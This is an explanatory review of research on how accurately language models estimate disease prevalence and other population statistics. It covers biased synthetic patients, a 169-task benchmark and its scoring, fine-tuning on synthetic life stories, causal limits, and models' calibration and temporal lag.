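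Newer models have improved little on this test. GPT-4o still described too many men for 73% of the 15 heart conditions in that study, compared with 93% for GPT-4. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated Zack's experiment with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning before they answer. For 14 of the 18 diagnoses with o3-mini and 16 with DeepSeek-R1, at least one racial group's share was wrong by more than 20 percentage points. The figure for GPT-4 was 12, but it comes from the published results rather than a new run, so the newer models may not be worse. The researchers also read the reasoning behind 20 of the patients DeepSeek-R1 described. The model justified its choices with phrases such as "more prevalent in", which describe relative risk, but gave no rates to serve as a baseline.

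Xing and Gouliev (2026), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, told five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to follow the US racial distribution when generating patients. All five deviated from it for all ten diseases tested, with GPT-4.1 the closest on average. Each patient came from a separate request, so a model could not use earlier patients to correct the balance. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, which tested three Chinese models against Chinese data, found a similar problem with sex. One model made 79.2% of its patients with high blood pressure male, compared with 42.4% in reality.

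Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, started from the person instead, which is closer to what someone does at home. Keough gave four inexpensive models, including Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, a person's race, gender identity, income level and relationship status, and had them fill in a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24. The instructions were to follow the statistical likelihood of symptoms, and they named federal data sources. Of the invented people, 18.2% reached the score at which treatment is considered, compared with 7.5% of American adults.

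Half of those people were transgender, which may explain part of the difference. But when Keough left them out, every group with NHANES data still scored between 2.8 and 5.5 points too high on average. Comparing the scores with the most recent survey round, in which Americans reported more depression, narrows these gaps but doesn't close them. Individual answers looked plausible, and only 2.7% of the high-scoring ones broke a basic rule for diagnosing depression, so someone who reads a single answer is unlikely to notice the error.

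### A pilot study of heart risk

For *Uncovering bias and variability in how large language models attribute cardiovascular risk*, Chan and Kwek (2025) wrote 30 prompts asking about risk in the style of a member of the public and sent each to GPT-4o mini three times. Six of the prompts, including one about a 60-year-old with chest pain and a history of depression, mentioned neither sex nor race. In 8 of the 18 replies to these six, the model gave the same risk range, 10% to 20%, for different patients. It either cited no source or credited the Framingham equation, which would not have produced that range. Because the range did not change with the patient's characteristics, it is at best a marginal probability.

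The other 24 prompts were questions about which of two groups had the higher risk, with and without a further risk factor. Adding the factor changed the answer about sex in two of six comparisons. The model rated men at higher risk than women until depression was added, then rated them equal. In the other comparison, it mostly rated them equal until smoking was added, then rated men higher. It always rated Black or South Asian patients at higher risk than white patients, with or without the added factor.

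Chan and Kwek are concerned that the model treats race as a fixed biological cause, but they acknowledge that its ranking of racial groups agrees with population data. A factor such as diabetes can raise everyone's risk without reversing that ranking. The study is also very small. It covers one model, and the three runs of each prompt add little because the researchers used a setting that removes most of the randomness from the replies.

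### Published prevalence figures are text too

Reporting bias matters less when text states how common a disease is. The CDC publishes the share of American adults with diabetes, and other websites repeat it. A model can learn that figure, 15.8%, as a fact, regardless of how often people write about diabetes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they neither searched The Pile for such statements nor asked the models for rates, so a model with a τ of zero might still have answered correctly if asked how common diabetes is.

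*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) makes the stronger claim that general-purpose models learn stereotyped associations from text instead of encoding explicit epidemiological priors. This is too strong if it means that a model cannot reproduce a published prevalence. It is more convincing as a claim about how models describe patients, because a model that can reproduce a figure may not use it when describing a patient.

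Larger models may also overcome some of the bias without any table. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models can overcome certain types of reporting bias. Colour is an easier test, though, because most objects have one typical colour, while how common a disease is varies between groups.

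A language model can also learn conflicting facts. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) describes a model whose output cited the CDC for the claim that diagnosed diabetes is more common in white Americans than in other groups. Elsewhere, the same model's output gave higher rates of type 2 diabetes for Black and Hispanic Americans, which matches the CDC data.

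A model with no figure to recall may rely on how familiar a disease is, which is hard to distinguish from knowing how common it is. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave eight small models the symptoms of real patients with rare diseases. No model named the right disease first for more than 4.6% of patients with the rarest diseases, but most did so for around 40% of patients with less rare ones. The less rare diseases were also better known, and a single well-known condition made up over a third of those cases. When Jiang and colleagues compared diseases with similar numbers of published cases, most of the gap remained, though they had few diseases to match. They also cite Chen et al. (2026), who found that accuracy followed the number of mentions in the medical literature and not prevalence.

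Published tables don't cover most questions about individual risk, including the 45-year-old woman's. Plečko and colleagues tested models on questions of this kind, checked whether the models had memorised the survey data, and tried to teach them the frequencies by fine-tuning on synthetic life stories.

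## A benchmark of 169 tasks on population statistics

Rankings of groups and invented patients give only indirect evidence of whether a model knows how common a disease is. A more direct test asks the model for the frequency in a stated group and compares the answer with a survey. In November 2025, Plečko and colleagues published such a test as a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule), with 169 tasks that draw on ten sources of US statistics.

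The researchers wanted to check a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who suggested in 2024 that humanity had found a universal way to approximate distributions. They take this to imply that large models may know the frequencies in real populations. Classical statistics gives a reason for doubt, because the data required to learn a distribution grow very quickly with the number of characteristics. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. Charles Stone showed in 1982 that when all one knows about a relationship is that it is smooth, the best achievable error shrinks in proportion to

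n^(−1/(2 + d))

where n is the number of observations and d is the number of characteristics. Halving the error therefore takes 2^(2 + d) times as much data, which is 8 times as much with one characteristic and 128 times as much with five.

### What the tasks ask

| Source | Topics of the tasks |
|---|---|
| American Community Survey | Employment, salary, education |
| NHANES | Diabetes, weight, alcohol |
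| BRFSS | Diabetes, high blood pressure, depression, asthma, heart attack, stroke, exercise |
| Medical Expenditure Panel Survey | Medical spending, visits, health insurance |
| National Survey on Drug Use and Health | Alcohol, cigarettes, marijuana, cocaine, heroin |
| Survey of Consumer Finances | Home ownership, assets, debt, spending on food |
| General Social Survey | Political views and party |
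| Department of Education | Sex of graduates by type of degree |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Sex and race by occupation |
| FBI arrest statistics | Sex and race by type of crime |

In each task, a model estimates how often an outcome occurs in different groups. In 75 tasks, a single characteristic defines the groups, as in "diabetes by age group". The other 94 combine two to five characteristics, as in "diabetes by age, education, sex, race and income", and have only yes-or-no outcomes. One task can involve hundreds of questions because each group is a separate question.

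The 94 tasks cover only eight outcomes. Of these tasks, 39 concern a disease, with 13 each on diabetes, high blood pressure and depression. The other 55 cover health insurance, cigarettes, marijuana, cocaine and home ownership, with 11 tasks each.

Plečko and colleagues introduce the benchmark with the 45-year-old woman's question about diabetes, but that question is not one of its tasks. The only task on diabetes and weight leaves out age and sex, and the 13 tasks that combine several characteristics don't include weight. Those 13 also rely on BRFSS, which counts only diagnosed diabetes.

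### Asking for an answer or for a probability

Plečko and colleagues questioned the models in two ways. In question-answer prompting, the model gets a multiple-choice question, such as whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, with A for "yes" and B for "no". As with the earlier question about diabetes, token probabilities of 0.01 for A and 0.03 for B give an estimate of 25% for "yes". The order of the options can influence a model, so they repeated each question with the answers in every order and averaged the results. When there were more than 120 orders, they used 120 chosen at random.

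In likelihood prompting, the researchers asked the model how likely it was that a 16-year-old had ever used marijuana. The model had 22 options: exactly 0%, twenty bands of five percentage points each, and exactly 100%. The researchers took the option with the highest token probability and used the middle of the band, so "0% to 5%" counted as 2.5%.

Likelihood prompting is closer to a patient asking for a percentage. Question-answer prompting has the weakness that Wagner and Abend describe, because the most accurate single answer is "no" for any disease that affects fewer than half of the group. But five-point bands are coarse for uncommon diseases. An estimate of 0.1% for the woman's risk would fall in the same band as every defensible estimate, from 2% to 5%.

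### How the score works

The score starts from the distance between the model's figures and the survey's:

D = Σₓ P(x) × Σᵧ |P(y | x) − P̃(y | x)|

Here x stands for a group, y for an answer, P for the survey's frequencies and P̃ for the model's. The formula adds up the errors for all answers within each group, then averages over the groups, giving larger groups more weight. With a yes-or-no outcome, an error of 10 points on "yes" always comes with an error of 10 points on "no", so D is twice the average error on "yes". The doubling cancels out in the score:

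score = 100 × max(0, 1 − D(model) / D(baseline))

The baseline is an answer that requires no knowledge of how the groups differ. For yes-or-no outcomes, it is whichever of two answers is closer to the truth. The first is 50% for every group. The second is the more common outcome every time, which means 0% for every group if the outcome affects less than half of the population and 100% if it affects more.

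Suppose a disease affects 5% of one group and 15% of another group of the same size.

| Answer for the 5% group | Answer for the 15% group | Average error (points) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 40 | 0 |
| 0% | 0% | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | 20% | 10 | 0 |
| 15% | 25% | 10 | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | 5 | 50 |
| 5% | 15% | 0 | 100 |

Always answering "no" is wrong by 5 points in one group and 15 in the other, for an average error of 10 points. Guessing 50% has an average error of 40 points, so the lower error of 10 is used as the cutoff, and a model with an average error of 10 or more scores 0. A model that answers 20% for both groups is wrong by 15 points and 5 points, which also averages 10 and scores 0. A model that answers 10% for both is wrong by 5 points each time and scores 100 × (1 − 5/10) = 50.

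For an uncommon disease, always answering "no" gives an average error equal to the prevalence. If the prevalence is 10%, a score of 33 therefore means the model's figures are wrong by 6.7 percentage points on average.

Under this rule, a model that answers 15% and 25% scores 0 because both figures are 10 points too high, even though it identifies the higher-risk group and gets the difference between the groups right. The score therefore gives no separate credit for discrimination. It also never falls below 0, so answering 60% for both groups earns the same score as answering 20% for both.

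The bands in likelihood prompting can lower the maximum score. The midpoints nearest to the true rates of 5% and 15% are 2.5 percentage points away, so even a model with perfect knowledge could score only 75 in this example. This example is unusually bad because both true rates lie on the border between two bands. If the true rates were 7.5% and 17.5%, the bands would not lower the maximum score, because both rates are midpoints.

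The surveys also contain sampling error. To allow for it, the researchers drew random resamples from each survey and gave a full 100 to any model whose distance from the survey could be due to chance alone. (The formula they print leaves out this step.)

### What the models scored

Most of the models have published weights, so anyone can download and run them. They included versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma 3, Phi-4 and DeepSeek. The table gives the best average score among them.

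| Way of asking | One characteristic (75 tasks) | Two to five characteristics (94 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answer | 22 | 17 |
| Likelihood | 41 | 33 |

Likelihood prompting scored about twice as high as question-answer prompting on both sets of tasks, so the models probably encode more about population statistics than their question-answer scores suggest. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) supports this reading. It used 448 problems to test whether models can produce samples that fit a known distribution, and the best model scored only 32.64%. In some failures, the model had no useful representation of the distribution. In others, the representation was roughly right, but the model kept producing the same few outputs. Question-answer prompting cannot distinguish these two kinds of failure.

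Instruction training probably doesn't fully explain the mismatch here, although *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* attributes this kind of mismatch to it. Plečko and colleagues compared several models with their base versions, which lack instruction training, and the base versions did no better on average.

Another possible explanation is that developers train models to be careful about race and sex, which could distort their answers. To test this, the researchers compared the 118 tasks that mention race or sex with the 51 that do not. Most models scored only slightly higher on the 51.

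Within the set of 94 tasks, scores did not clearly fall as characteristics were added, so these results don't show the curse of dimensionality. Plečko and colleagues think they may have had too few tasks of each kind to detect it. The drop from 41 to 33 is not good evidence for it, because the 94 tasks use only four of the ten sources and leave out the four on which the models did best.

Those four cover arrests, the census questions, college degrees and occupations. Government websites publish the exact statistics behind the tasks on arrests, degrees and occupations, so the models may have seen them in training. The researchers looked for memorisation using question entropy, which is roughly how hard the text of a question is for a model to predict. If a model had memorised the questions along with their answers, those questions should have low entropy and high scores. In Llama 3 8B and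 Phi-4, entropy and score were unrelated.

This is evidence against memorisation of question-and-answer pairs, but not against learning from the published tables, which are worded differently. Learning from the tables would be good for patients, because a correct figure is just as useful to them if the model recalled it from a CDC table.

### Always giving the average

OpenAI does not reveal token probabilities for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, so the researchers tested these models only with likelihood prompting. To limit the cost, they used 63 of the 94 tasks, each requiring no more than 250 questions. Both models scored higher than all the open models on these tasks.

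Neither reached 46, the average score for giving the overall mean every time. This mean baseline uses no information about the person, so on the diabetes tasks it gives a 25-year-old and an 80-year-old the same national rate. In the example with true rates of 5% and 15%, it answers 10% for both groups and scores 50. Its score falls as the groups differ more. With true rates of 9% and 11% it would score 90, and with 0% and 20% it would score 0.

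On average across these tasks, someone would therefore get a more accurate figure from the survey's national average than from asking GPT-4.1 about their own group. This is the benchmark's most useful result for patients, because the reason to ask a chatbot instead of looking up the national average is to get an answer that fits them.

The comparison is less fair as a measure of what the models have learned, because the researchers calculated the mean from the survey itself, while the models had to recall or estimate it. A score below 46 also doesn't show that a model has learned nothing about how groups differ. Its answers might have the right differences but the wrong overall level, like those of the model that answers 15% and 25%. Subtracting 10 points from each of that model's answers would give it a perfect score.

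da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, measured the level and the differences separately, although for attitudes instead of diseases. They compared models with survey answers on happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust in five countries. The respondents formed up to 687 groups by country, age, sex, education and other characteristics. Giving every group the same overall average was at least as accurate as the model in 157 of 164 tests.

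They then compared every pair of groups to check whether those with similar answers in the survey also had similar answers in the model's output. A correlation of 1 would mean the model had the pattern exactly right, and 0 would mean no relation. The median was 0.06. These models were usually close to the overall average but got almost none of the differences between groups right. Attitudes may be harder to predict from age and education than high blood pressure is, so models could do better on diseases.

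The same data show signs of progress. Da Silva and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent OpenAI model, with the stored answers of a much older model from the GPT-3 family. They made 120 comparisons within particular groups, such as age groups and countries. The newer model came closer to the true pattern in 109 of them, but closer to the overall average in only 54.

Plečko and colleagues tested only models that predate 2026, so a current model might score above 46. A later benchmark, OpenEstimate, also requires models to state how uncertain they are.

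### Whether models have any of this knowledge

In their abstract, Plečko and colleagues conclude that language models "do not contain knowledge on observational distributions". In their results section, they are more cautious and interpret scores above 0 as a sign of some knowledge. The cautious interpretation fits the data better, because a model that scores 41 on a task has 41% less error than an uninformed answer.

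*Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026) also found that models have partial knowledge of population statistics. A GPT model and a Gemini model generated imaginary survey respondents for Colorado and Mississippi, and the study compared them with real health survey data. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, ranged from 0.022 to 0.046. Both models correctly made people in Colorado healthier than people in Mississippi, though they slightly exaggerated Colorado's health. Both also generated too few people without health coverage.

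These comparisons looked at one variable at a time within a state, so they resemble the benchmark's easier tasks. A model could correctly estimate the shares of women, of people in their forties and of people with diabetes, and still give the wrong share of women in their forties who have diabetes.

Together, the two studies suggest that models contain partial information about populations, and that this information is more accurate for overall figures than for specific groups.

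### Teaching the frequencies with life stories

One way to give a model frequencies it lacks is to train it on more data. Plečko and colleagues sampled 2,500 people from the drug survey and 2,500 from BRFSS, and had a Gemma model turn each record into a short story. One is about Eleanor, a 52-year-old college graduate in Ohio with a BMI of 25.84 and no diabetes. The researchers then fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, by continuing their training on the stories.

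Such stories largely avoid reporting bias, because everyone in the sample gets one story of limited length.

Fine-tuning still helped very little. With likelihood prompting on the drug survey, Llama improved on six of the ten tasks with one characteristic and Mistral on three. Both models scored 0 on all 33 tasks that combined characteristics, before and after fine-tuning. On the BRFSS tasks with one characteristic, Llama improved on four and dropped to 0 on another, while Mistral improved on one and got worse on three. Neither model improved on any BRFSS task that combined characteristics.

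Scores with question-answer prompting hardly changed on the drug survey, and they rose on some BRFSS tasks and fell on others. The researchers had reason to expect larger gains with this method, because the stories contain "yes" and "no" cases in the correct proportions and the method reads the model's token probabilities directly.

The small number of stories may explain part of the failure. Suppose 25 of the 2,500 people belong to a group in which the true rate of an outcome is 10%. The rate among those 25 people has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 25), or 6 percentage points, and misses the true rate by about 5 points on average. Someone who counted cases in the stories would score about 50 if all groups were like this one. With five people per group, counting would do no better than always answering "no".

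Even a perfect learner would therefore fail on the most detailed combinations. But 18 of the 33 drug tasks combine only two characteristics, and many of those groups would contain enough people for a useful count. The zeros suggest that the models did not learn the frequencies in the stories. This evidence covers only two small models and one training method.

Training on the summary statistics themselves might have worked better. Plečko and colleagues decided against it because it would teach the models facts, and they wanted to know whether models learn frequencies from ordinary text. That reason doesn't matter to someone who only needs the right number.

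da Silva and colleagues tried a different kind of fine-tuning, using survey answers from Germany or Mexico to train six open models. The training questions did not include the four they tested, so improvement would have required the models to generalise. Training on German answers raised the models' overall score in 21 of 48 comparisons and lowered it in 23. Training on Mexican answers raised it in 19 and lowered it in 23.

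### What the web-search test could detect

GPT-4.1 scored 0 on the same 11 tasks with and without web search. Eight of the tasks were about marijuana, two about health insurance and one about cigarettes. None was about a disease, so the result has little direct bearing on medical questions.

The scoring rule could also have hidden an improvement, especially on tasks where the model scored 0 without web search. In the example with true rates of 5% and 15%, suppose a model answers 60% for both groups without web search and 21% with it. Its average error falls from 50 points to 11, but it scores 0 both times because the error is still above the threshold of 10.

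A score of 0 is also easier to get on some outcomes than on others. If 45% of one group and 55% of another have tried marijuana, answering 50% for both is wrong by only 5 points, so any model with an average error of 5 points or more scores 0. A model with an average error of 5 points would score 50 on a disease that affects 5% of one group and 15% of the other. Web search did not make GPT-4.1 accurate on these tasks, but it may still have helped.

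### "How far would my risk fall if I lost weight?"

A woman who has just heard her risk of diabetes might well ask whether losing weight would lower it, and survey frequencies alone cannot answer that. Among people without a diagnosis in NHANES, 3.1% of those in her weight group have diabetes, compared with 1.7% of those with a BMI below 25. If weight causes the whole difference, losing enough weight might eventually lower a 3.1% risk to 1.7%. If an inherited trait causes both weight gain and diabetes, and weight itself has no effect, the risk would stay at 3.1%. The second explanation is unrealistic for diabetes, but both would produce the same survey table.

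The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions of this kind into three layers.

| Layer | Activity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observational | Seeing | How common is diabetes among people who weigh less than I do? |
| 2. Interventional | Doing | How far would my risk fall if I lost weight? |
| 3. Counterfactual | Imagining | I have diabetes. Would I have it if I had lost weight ten years ago? |

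In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved that information from a lower layer is almost never enough to answer questions in a higher one, a result they call the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. It applies to structural causal models, which are sets of equations that determine each characteristic from the others and from outside influences. For almost any such model, there is another that agrees with it on everything in the lower layer but disagrees in the higher one. "Almost" means that if a model were drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution, the chance of drawing an exception would be zero.

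In one invented example, a drug lowers survival but appears to help. If everyone took it, 25% of patients would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. Yet 74% of patients who take it survive, compared with 32% of those who do not, because doctors give it mainly to people with a natural resistance to the disease, who usually survive anyway. A Layer 3 question is what share of the patients who went without the drug and died it would have saved. The answer is only about 2%.

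*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) estimates how much information observations can leave out. In one constructed family of systems, a short description of fixed length is enough to answer every observational question, but the information needed to answer the questions about interventions grows with the square of the number of variables. This is a worst case, and it applies to a model that learns from observations alone, whereas language models also learn from reports of experiments.

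Plečko and colleagues use the hierarchy to extend their conclusion from frequencies to causes. They present the theorem that neither the observational distribution nor causal assumptions alone determine the effects of interventions. They derive the corollary that if a model's distribution differs from the true one, its answers about interventions or counterfactuals are not guaranteed to be valid. Low benchmark scores would then also be a reason to distrust a chatbot's answer about losing weight.

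The claim about causal assumptions is easy to accept, because a person can know that weight affects diabetes without knowing by how much. But the claim is not part of the theorem that Bareinboim and colleagues state.

The corollary gives little reason to think that a particular answer is wrong. It applies whenever the model's distribution differs at all from the true one, and every survey differs slightly from the population it samples. By the same reasoning, nobody could guarantee a causal conclusion drawn from NHANES. The corollary doesn't cover how large the difference is or whether it affects the question, which is what matters in practice. Bareinboim and colleagues also warn against reading their theorem as a general impossibility result. Researchers can often work out the effect of an intervention from survey data if they add justified assumptions about what causes what.

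A chatbot may also have learned the effect of weight loss directly from published randomised trials, in which researchers assign some people to a weight-loss programme and compare them with others. These trials measure the effect of an intervention, so a model that has learned their results has Layer 2 information without deriving it from survey frequencies. It could correctly answer that losing weight lowers the risk of diabetes even if it scored 0 on every diabetes task in the benchmark.

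But her question is how far the risk would fall, and the answer also depends on the population frequencies. Suppose a trial found that losing weight halves the risk of diabetes, and that this applies to her. Starting from the estimate of 3.4%, her risk would fall by 1.7 percentage points. A chatbot that started from 12% would predict a fall of 6 points, more than three times as much, even if it had the effect of weight loss right.

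## Later tests of how much a model's estimate is worth

The 169-task benchmark accepted one figure for each group, so a guess and a well-founded estimate earned the same score if the figures matched. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and Andreas also asked models to state their uncertainty. Their benchmark has 178 quantities: 74 from NHANES, 61 from a database of company finances and 43 from job listings.

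Most of the quantities describe a group defined by one to three conditions that a program picked at random. One example is the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level within a certain range. Hardly anyone would publish such a number, so a model has to estimate it from related knowledge. The conditions also had to shift the figure by at least 5% from the national average, so that repeating that average would not give the right answer.

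### Estimates in the form of a prior

The models gave each answer as a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution that describes what someone expects before seeing any data. The usual prior for a prevalence is a Beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*). It is equivalent to having already seen *a* people with the disease and *b* without it. The estimate is *a* / (*a* + *b*), and a larger total, *a* + *b*, means more confidence.

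The priors Beta(2, 18) and Beta(20, 180) both put the prevalence at 10%, but the second carries as much weight as ten times the data. Each new person with the disease adds one to the first number, and each person without it adds one to the second. If five people are tested and two have the disease, Beta(2, 18) becomes Beta(4, 21) and the estimate rises to 16%, while Beta(20, 180) becomes Beta(22, 183) and the estimate rises only to 10.7%. The larger counts keep the estimate close to the prior, which helps if the prior is right but does harm if it is wrong.

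Renda and colleagues compared the models with a baseline that has no medical knowledge. The baseline starts with a Beta(1, 1) prior, under which every prevalence from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and updates it using data from five people drawn at random from the group. If k of the five have the disease, the baseline's estimate is (k + 1) / 7.

Suppose the true prevalence is 10%.

| People with the disease among the five | How often this happens | Baseline's estimate | Error (points) |
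|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 14.3% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 33% | 28.6% | 18.6 |
| 2 | 7% | 42.9% | 32.9 |
| 3 or more | 1% | 57.1% or more | 47.1 or more |

With data from five people, the average error is 11.4 percentage points. Answering 0% or 20% every time would give an error of only 10 points, so data from five people is of very little use when the disease is uncommon. With 20 people, the average error falls to 5.5 points.

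### How the models compared with small samples

The six models were two versions of Llama 3.1, a GPT-4 model, Qwen3, o3-mini and o4-mini. The newest, o4-mini and Qwen3, date from spring 2025. The smaller Llama model misread the units so badly that Renda and colleagues left it out of most comparisons. None of the models could search the web.

They conclude that, overall, a model's prior is worth about five samples from the population. The health results for o4-mini were better.

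| Share of health quantities for which | Sample of 5 people | Sample of 10 | Sample of 20 | Sample of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini's estimate beat the sample | 74.3% | 59.5% | 47.3% | 37.8% |
| o4-mini's prior plus the sample beat the sample alone | 70.4% | 65.1% | 56.6% | 50.4% |

On health, o4-mini's estimates were therefore about as accurate as those from a sample of between 10 and 20 people. Its pay estimates were less accurate than those from a sample of five, which they beat only 37% of the time.

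These percentages measure how often the model's estimate was closer than the baseline's, not how large its errors were. Most models had an average error no smaller than that of a five-person sample, and some had a much larger one, so a few of their misses must have been large. The health quantities also include averages such as weight and cholesterol, for which the baseline is weak. If weights in a group have a standard deviation of 20 kg, the average of five people typically differs from the true average by 20 / √5, or about 9 kg, and a model can do better than that by knowing roughly what adults weigh.

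The bottom row of the table shows that a researcher who has examined ten people can usually improve the estimate by starting from o4-mini's prior instead of assuming no prior knowledge. A patient at home receives only the prior because they have no sample to combine with it.

### Confidence and accuracy

A rough estimate would do less harm if the model indicated which of its figures were rough. In Renda and colleagues' detailed results, models tended to be more accurate on health when they were more confident, but confidence was not a reliable guide on company finances and pay. Their summary describes the link between confidence and accuracy as weak in all areas.

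The health priors were still too confident overall. A model can be right to be surer of one estimate than another and still be too sure of both, just as a chatbot can rank patients correctly while overstating every risk. Renda and colleagues also scored each prior as a whole, using a measure that penalises distributions for being far from the truth or too spread out. On health, every model scored worse than the five-person baseline, by 17% for o4-mini and 86% for the GPT-4 model.

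All the models also tended to overestimate, with the true value falling in the lowest quarter of their stated distributions more than a quarter of the time. If they overestimate disease rates too, their estimates would alarm people more often than falsely reassure them.

Renda and colleagues found that changing the system prompt, the way they asked for the prior, or the settings for randomness and reasoning effort made little difference.

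### Diabetes probabilities and survey frequencies

*Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that is closer to a patient's question, which describes a person and asks about a disease. This is the February version of the study that compared models' advice with their stated probabilities. It covers diabetes, structural heart disease, and fever and colic in children. The models were DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning.

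For diabetes, the true probabilities come from BRFSS. The researchers used 21 characteristics, including age, income, weight, exercise and self-rated health. They arranged these and diabetes in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which characteristics depend directly on which others. They filled in the network with observed frequencies, using only combinations that at least 100 respondents shared. They then used the network to calculate the probability of diabetes for each description. A 10% frequency among 100 people has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the "true" probabilities are somewhat uncertain.

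A typical description was of a woman with a household income below $25,000 who did not eat fruit every day and rated her health as fair. The model estimated the probability that she had diabetes or prediabetes, a milder rise in blood sugar. Because BRFSS misses undiagnosed disease, a model that correctly allowed for undiagnosed cases would appear to overestimate the probability.

Yamin and colleagues report each model's root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses, averaged over the four tasks. It was 22 percentage points for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, 23 for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and 34 for Llama 4 Scout. Answering 50% every time would give an error of 29 points if the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The researchers chose the heart disease cases to have roughly that spread, but the other tasks may differ, so the comparison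 is loose. Still, errors above 20 points are far too large for someone deciding whether a risk is 3% or 12%.

In another version of the prompt, the researchers told the models to consider the probability of the condition in the general population and then update it with the evidence. This is the right procedure, but the prompt didn't supply the population probability. The instruction raised the error to 28 points for GPT-5 with high reasoning and to 27 for DeepSeek R1. Only Llama 4 Scout's error fell, to 28.

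### Whether the models acted on their stated probabilities

The models also had to decide whether each patient had the condition, and the researchers checked whether the models said "yes" more often when they stated a higher probability. The researchers repeated each question and tried a prompt that explained how the answer would be scored, information that should not affect a patient's risk. These are the diabetes results.

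| Model | Typical variation when the question is repeated (points) | Typical change when the prompt mentions scoring (points) | Comparisons in which a higher stated probability went with significantly fewer "yes" decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 4.5 | 7.2 | 0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10.0 | 8.6 | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10.0 | 11.4 | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.0 | 25.2 | 50% |

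Llama 4 Scout's stated probabilities were a poor guide to its decisions. They were the most stable when the researchers repeated the question, but moved by 25 points when the prompt mentioned scoring. Someone who asks a chatbot the same question three times and gets similar figures therefore learns little about whether they are right.

GPT-5's decisions were much more consistent with its probabilities. With high reasoning, it had no significant violations of this kind on any of the four tasks. Its average error was still 23 points, so a model can act consistently on a probability that is wrong.

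The researchers also checked whether the probabilities were consistent with each other. Suppose half of the women who match a description exercise, and the risk is 5% for those who do and 15% for those who don't. The risk for a woman who hasn't mentioned exercise must then be 10%:

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 15% = 10%

The language models usually broke this rule by much more than a statistical model trained on the true probabilities did. When a patient adds a detail, the estimated risk may therefore change by more or less than the detail justifies.

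### Right about the population, wrong about the group

Studies have tested newer models' estimates of survey answers, mostly about opinions. In *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer. They asked it how a randomly chosen member of a survey panel had answered six questions.

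| Question | Survey | Model | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a retirement account | 56.4% | 69.7% | 13.3 |
| Has debt from medical bills | 30.0% | 32.0% | 2.0 |
| Outlook for public education in 2050 | 44.7% | 28.7% | 16.0 |
| Outlook for political division in 2050 | 70.0% | 76.7% | 6.7 |
| Men and women are similar as parents | 33.5% | 57.0% | 23.5 |
| Men and women are similar at work | 63.3% | 61.3% | 1.9 |

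The questions about retirement accounts and medical debt both concern facts, but the error on one was more than six times the error on the other, so factual questions are not automatically easier for a model.

The question with the most accurate answer in the table also had the largest error in the study, which was for one subgroup. Among women who said they had traditional values, 62.4% considered men and women similar at work, but the model estimated 19.7%, which is 42.7 points too low. The model correctly estimated that this opinion was less common among women with traditional values, but it greatly exaggerated the difference. GPT-4 also exaggerated real differences when it invented patients.

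Wu and Xiao also explain how little the overall shares reveal about combinations. If P(A) and P(B) are the shares of people with two characteristics, the share with both can lie anywhere within these limits:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

Suppose 10% of adults have diabetes and 30% have high blood pressure. The share with both could range from 0% to 10%, so the risk of diabetes among people with high blood pressure could range from 0% to 33%. In the survey, 28.0% of people had both credit card debt and a car loan, while the model's answers implied 16.1%.

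Wu and Xiao chose their questions by hand and tested one model, so their results don't show how common such errors are. They also note that nobody can measure these errors without data from people, because the model's probabilities look the same whether they are right or wrong.

### Figures that lag behind the present

Prevalence changes over time, and a model may reproduce an old figure. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, compared four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with the World Values Survey. Since the 1980s, the survey has asked people in many countries about matters such as religion, authority and tolerance. The models estimated how people in 40 countries would answer, and the researchers converted the answers into positions on a map with two axes.

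All four models placed countries fairly close to their latest surveyed positions. The average distance was between 0.15 and 0.24 units, while a typical country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map. But for many countries, the model's answer matched an older survey better than the latest one. The best-matching survey was on average 4.5 years older than the latest for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 7 years older for Claude Opus 4.8. Adding the year of the latest survey to the question made almost no difference. In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models' answers reflected only about half to two thirds of the change.

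A similar lag would matter little for diabetes. The age-adjusted share of American adults with a diagnosis has risen by about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1999–2000, so a figure 4.5 to 7 years old would be too low by about one point. The same lag would matter far more for an infection whose prevalence can double in a few weeks. The map may also make the models look more accurate than they are on single questions, because each position averages several answers and errors in opposite directions cancel out.

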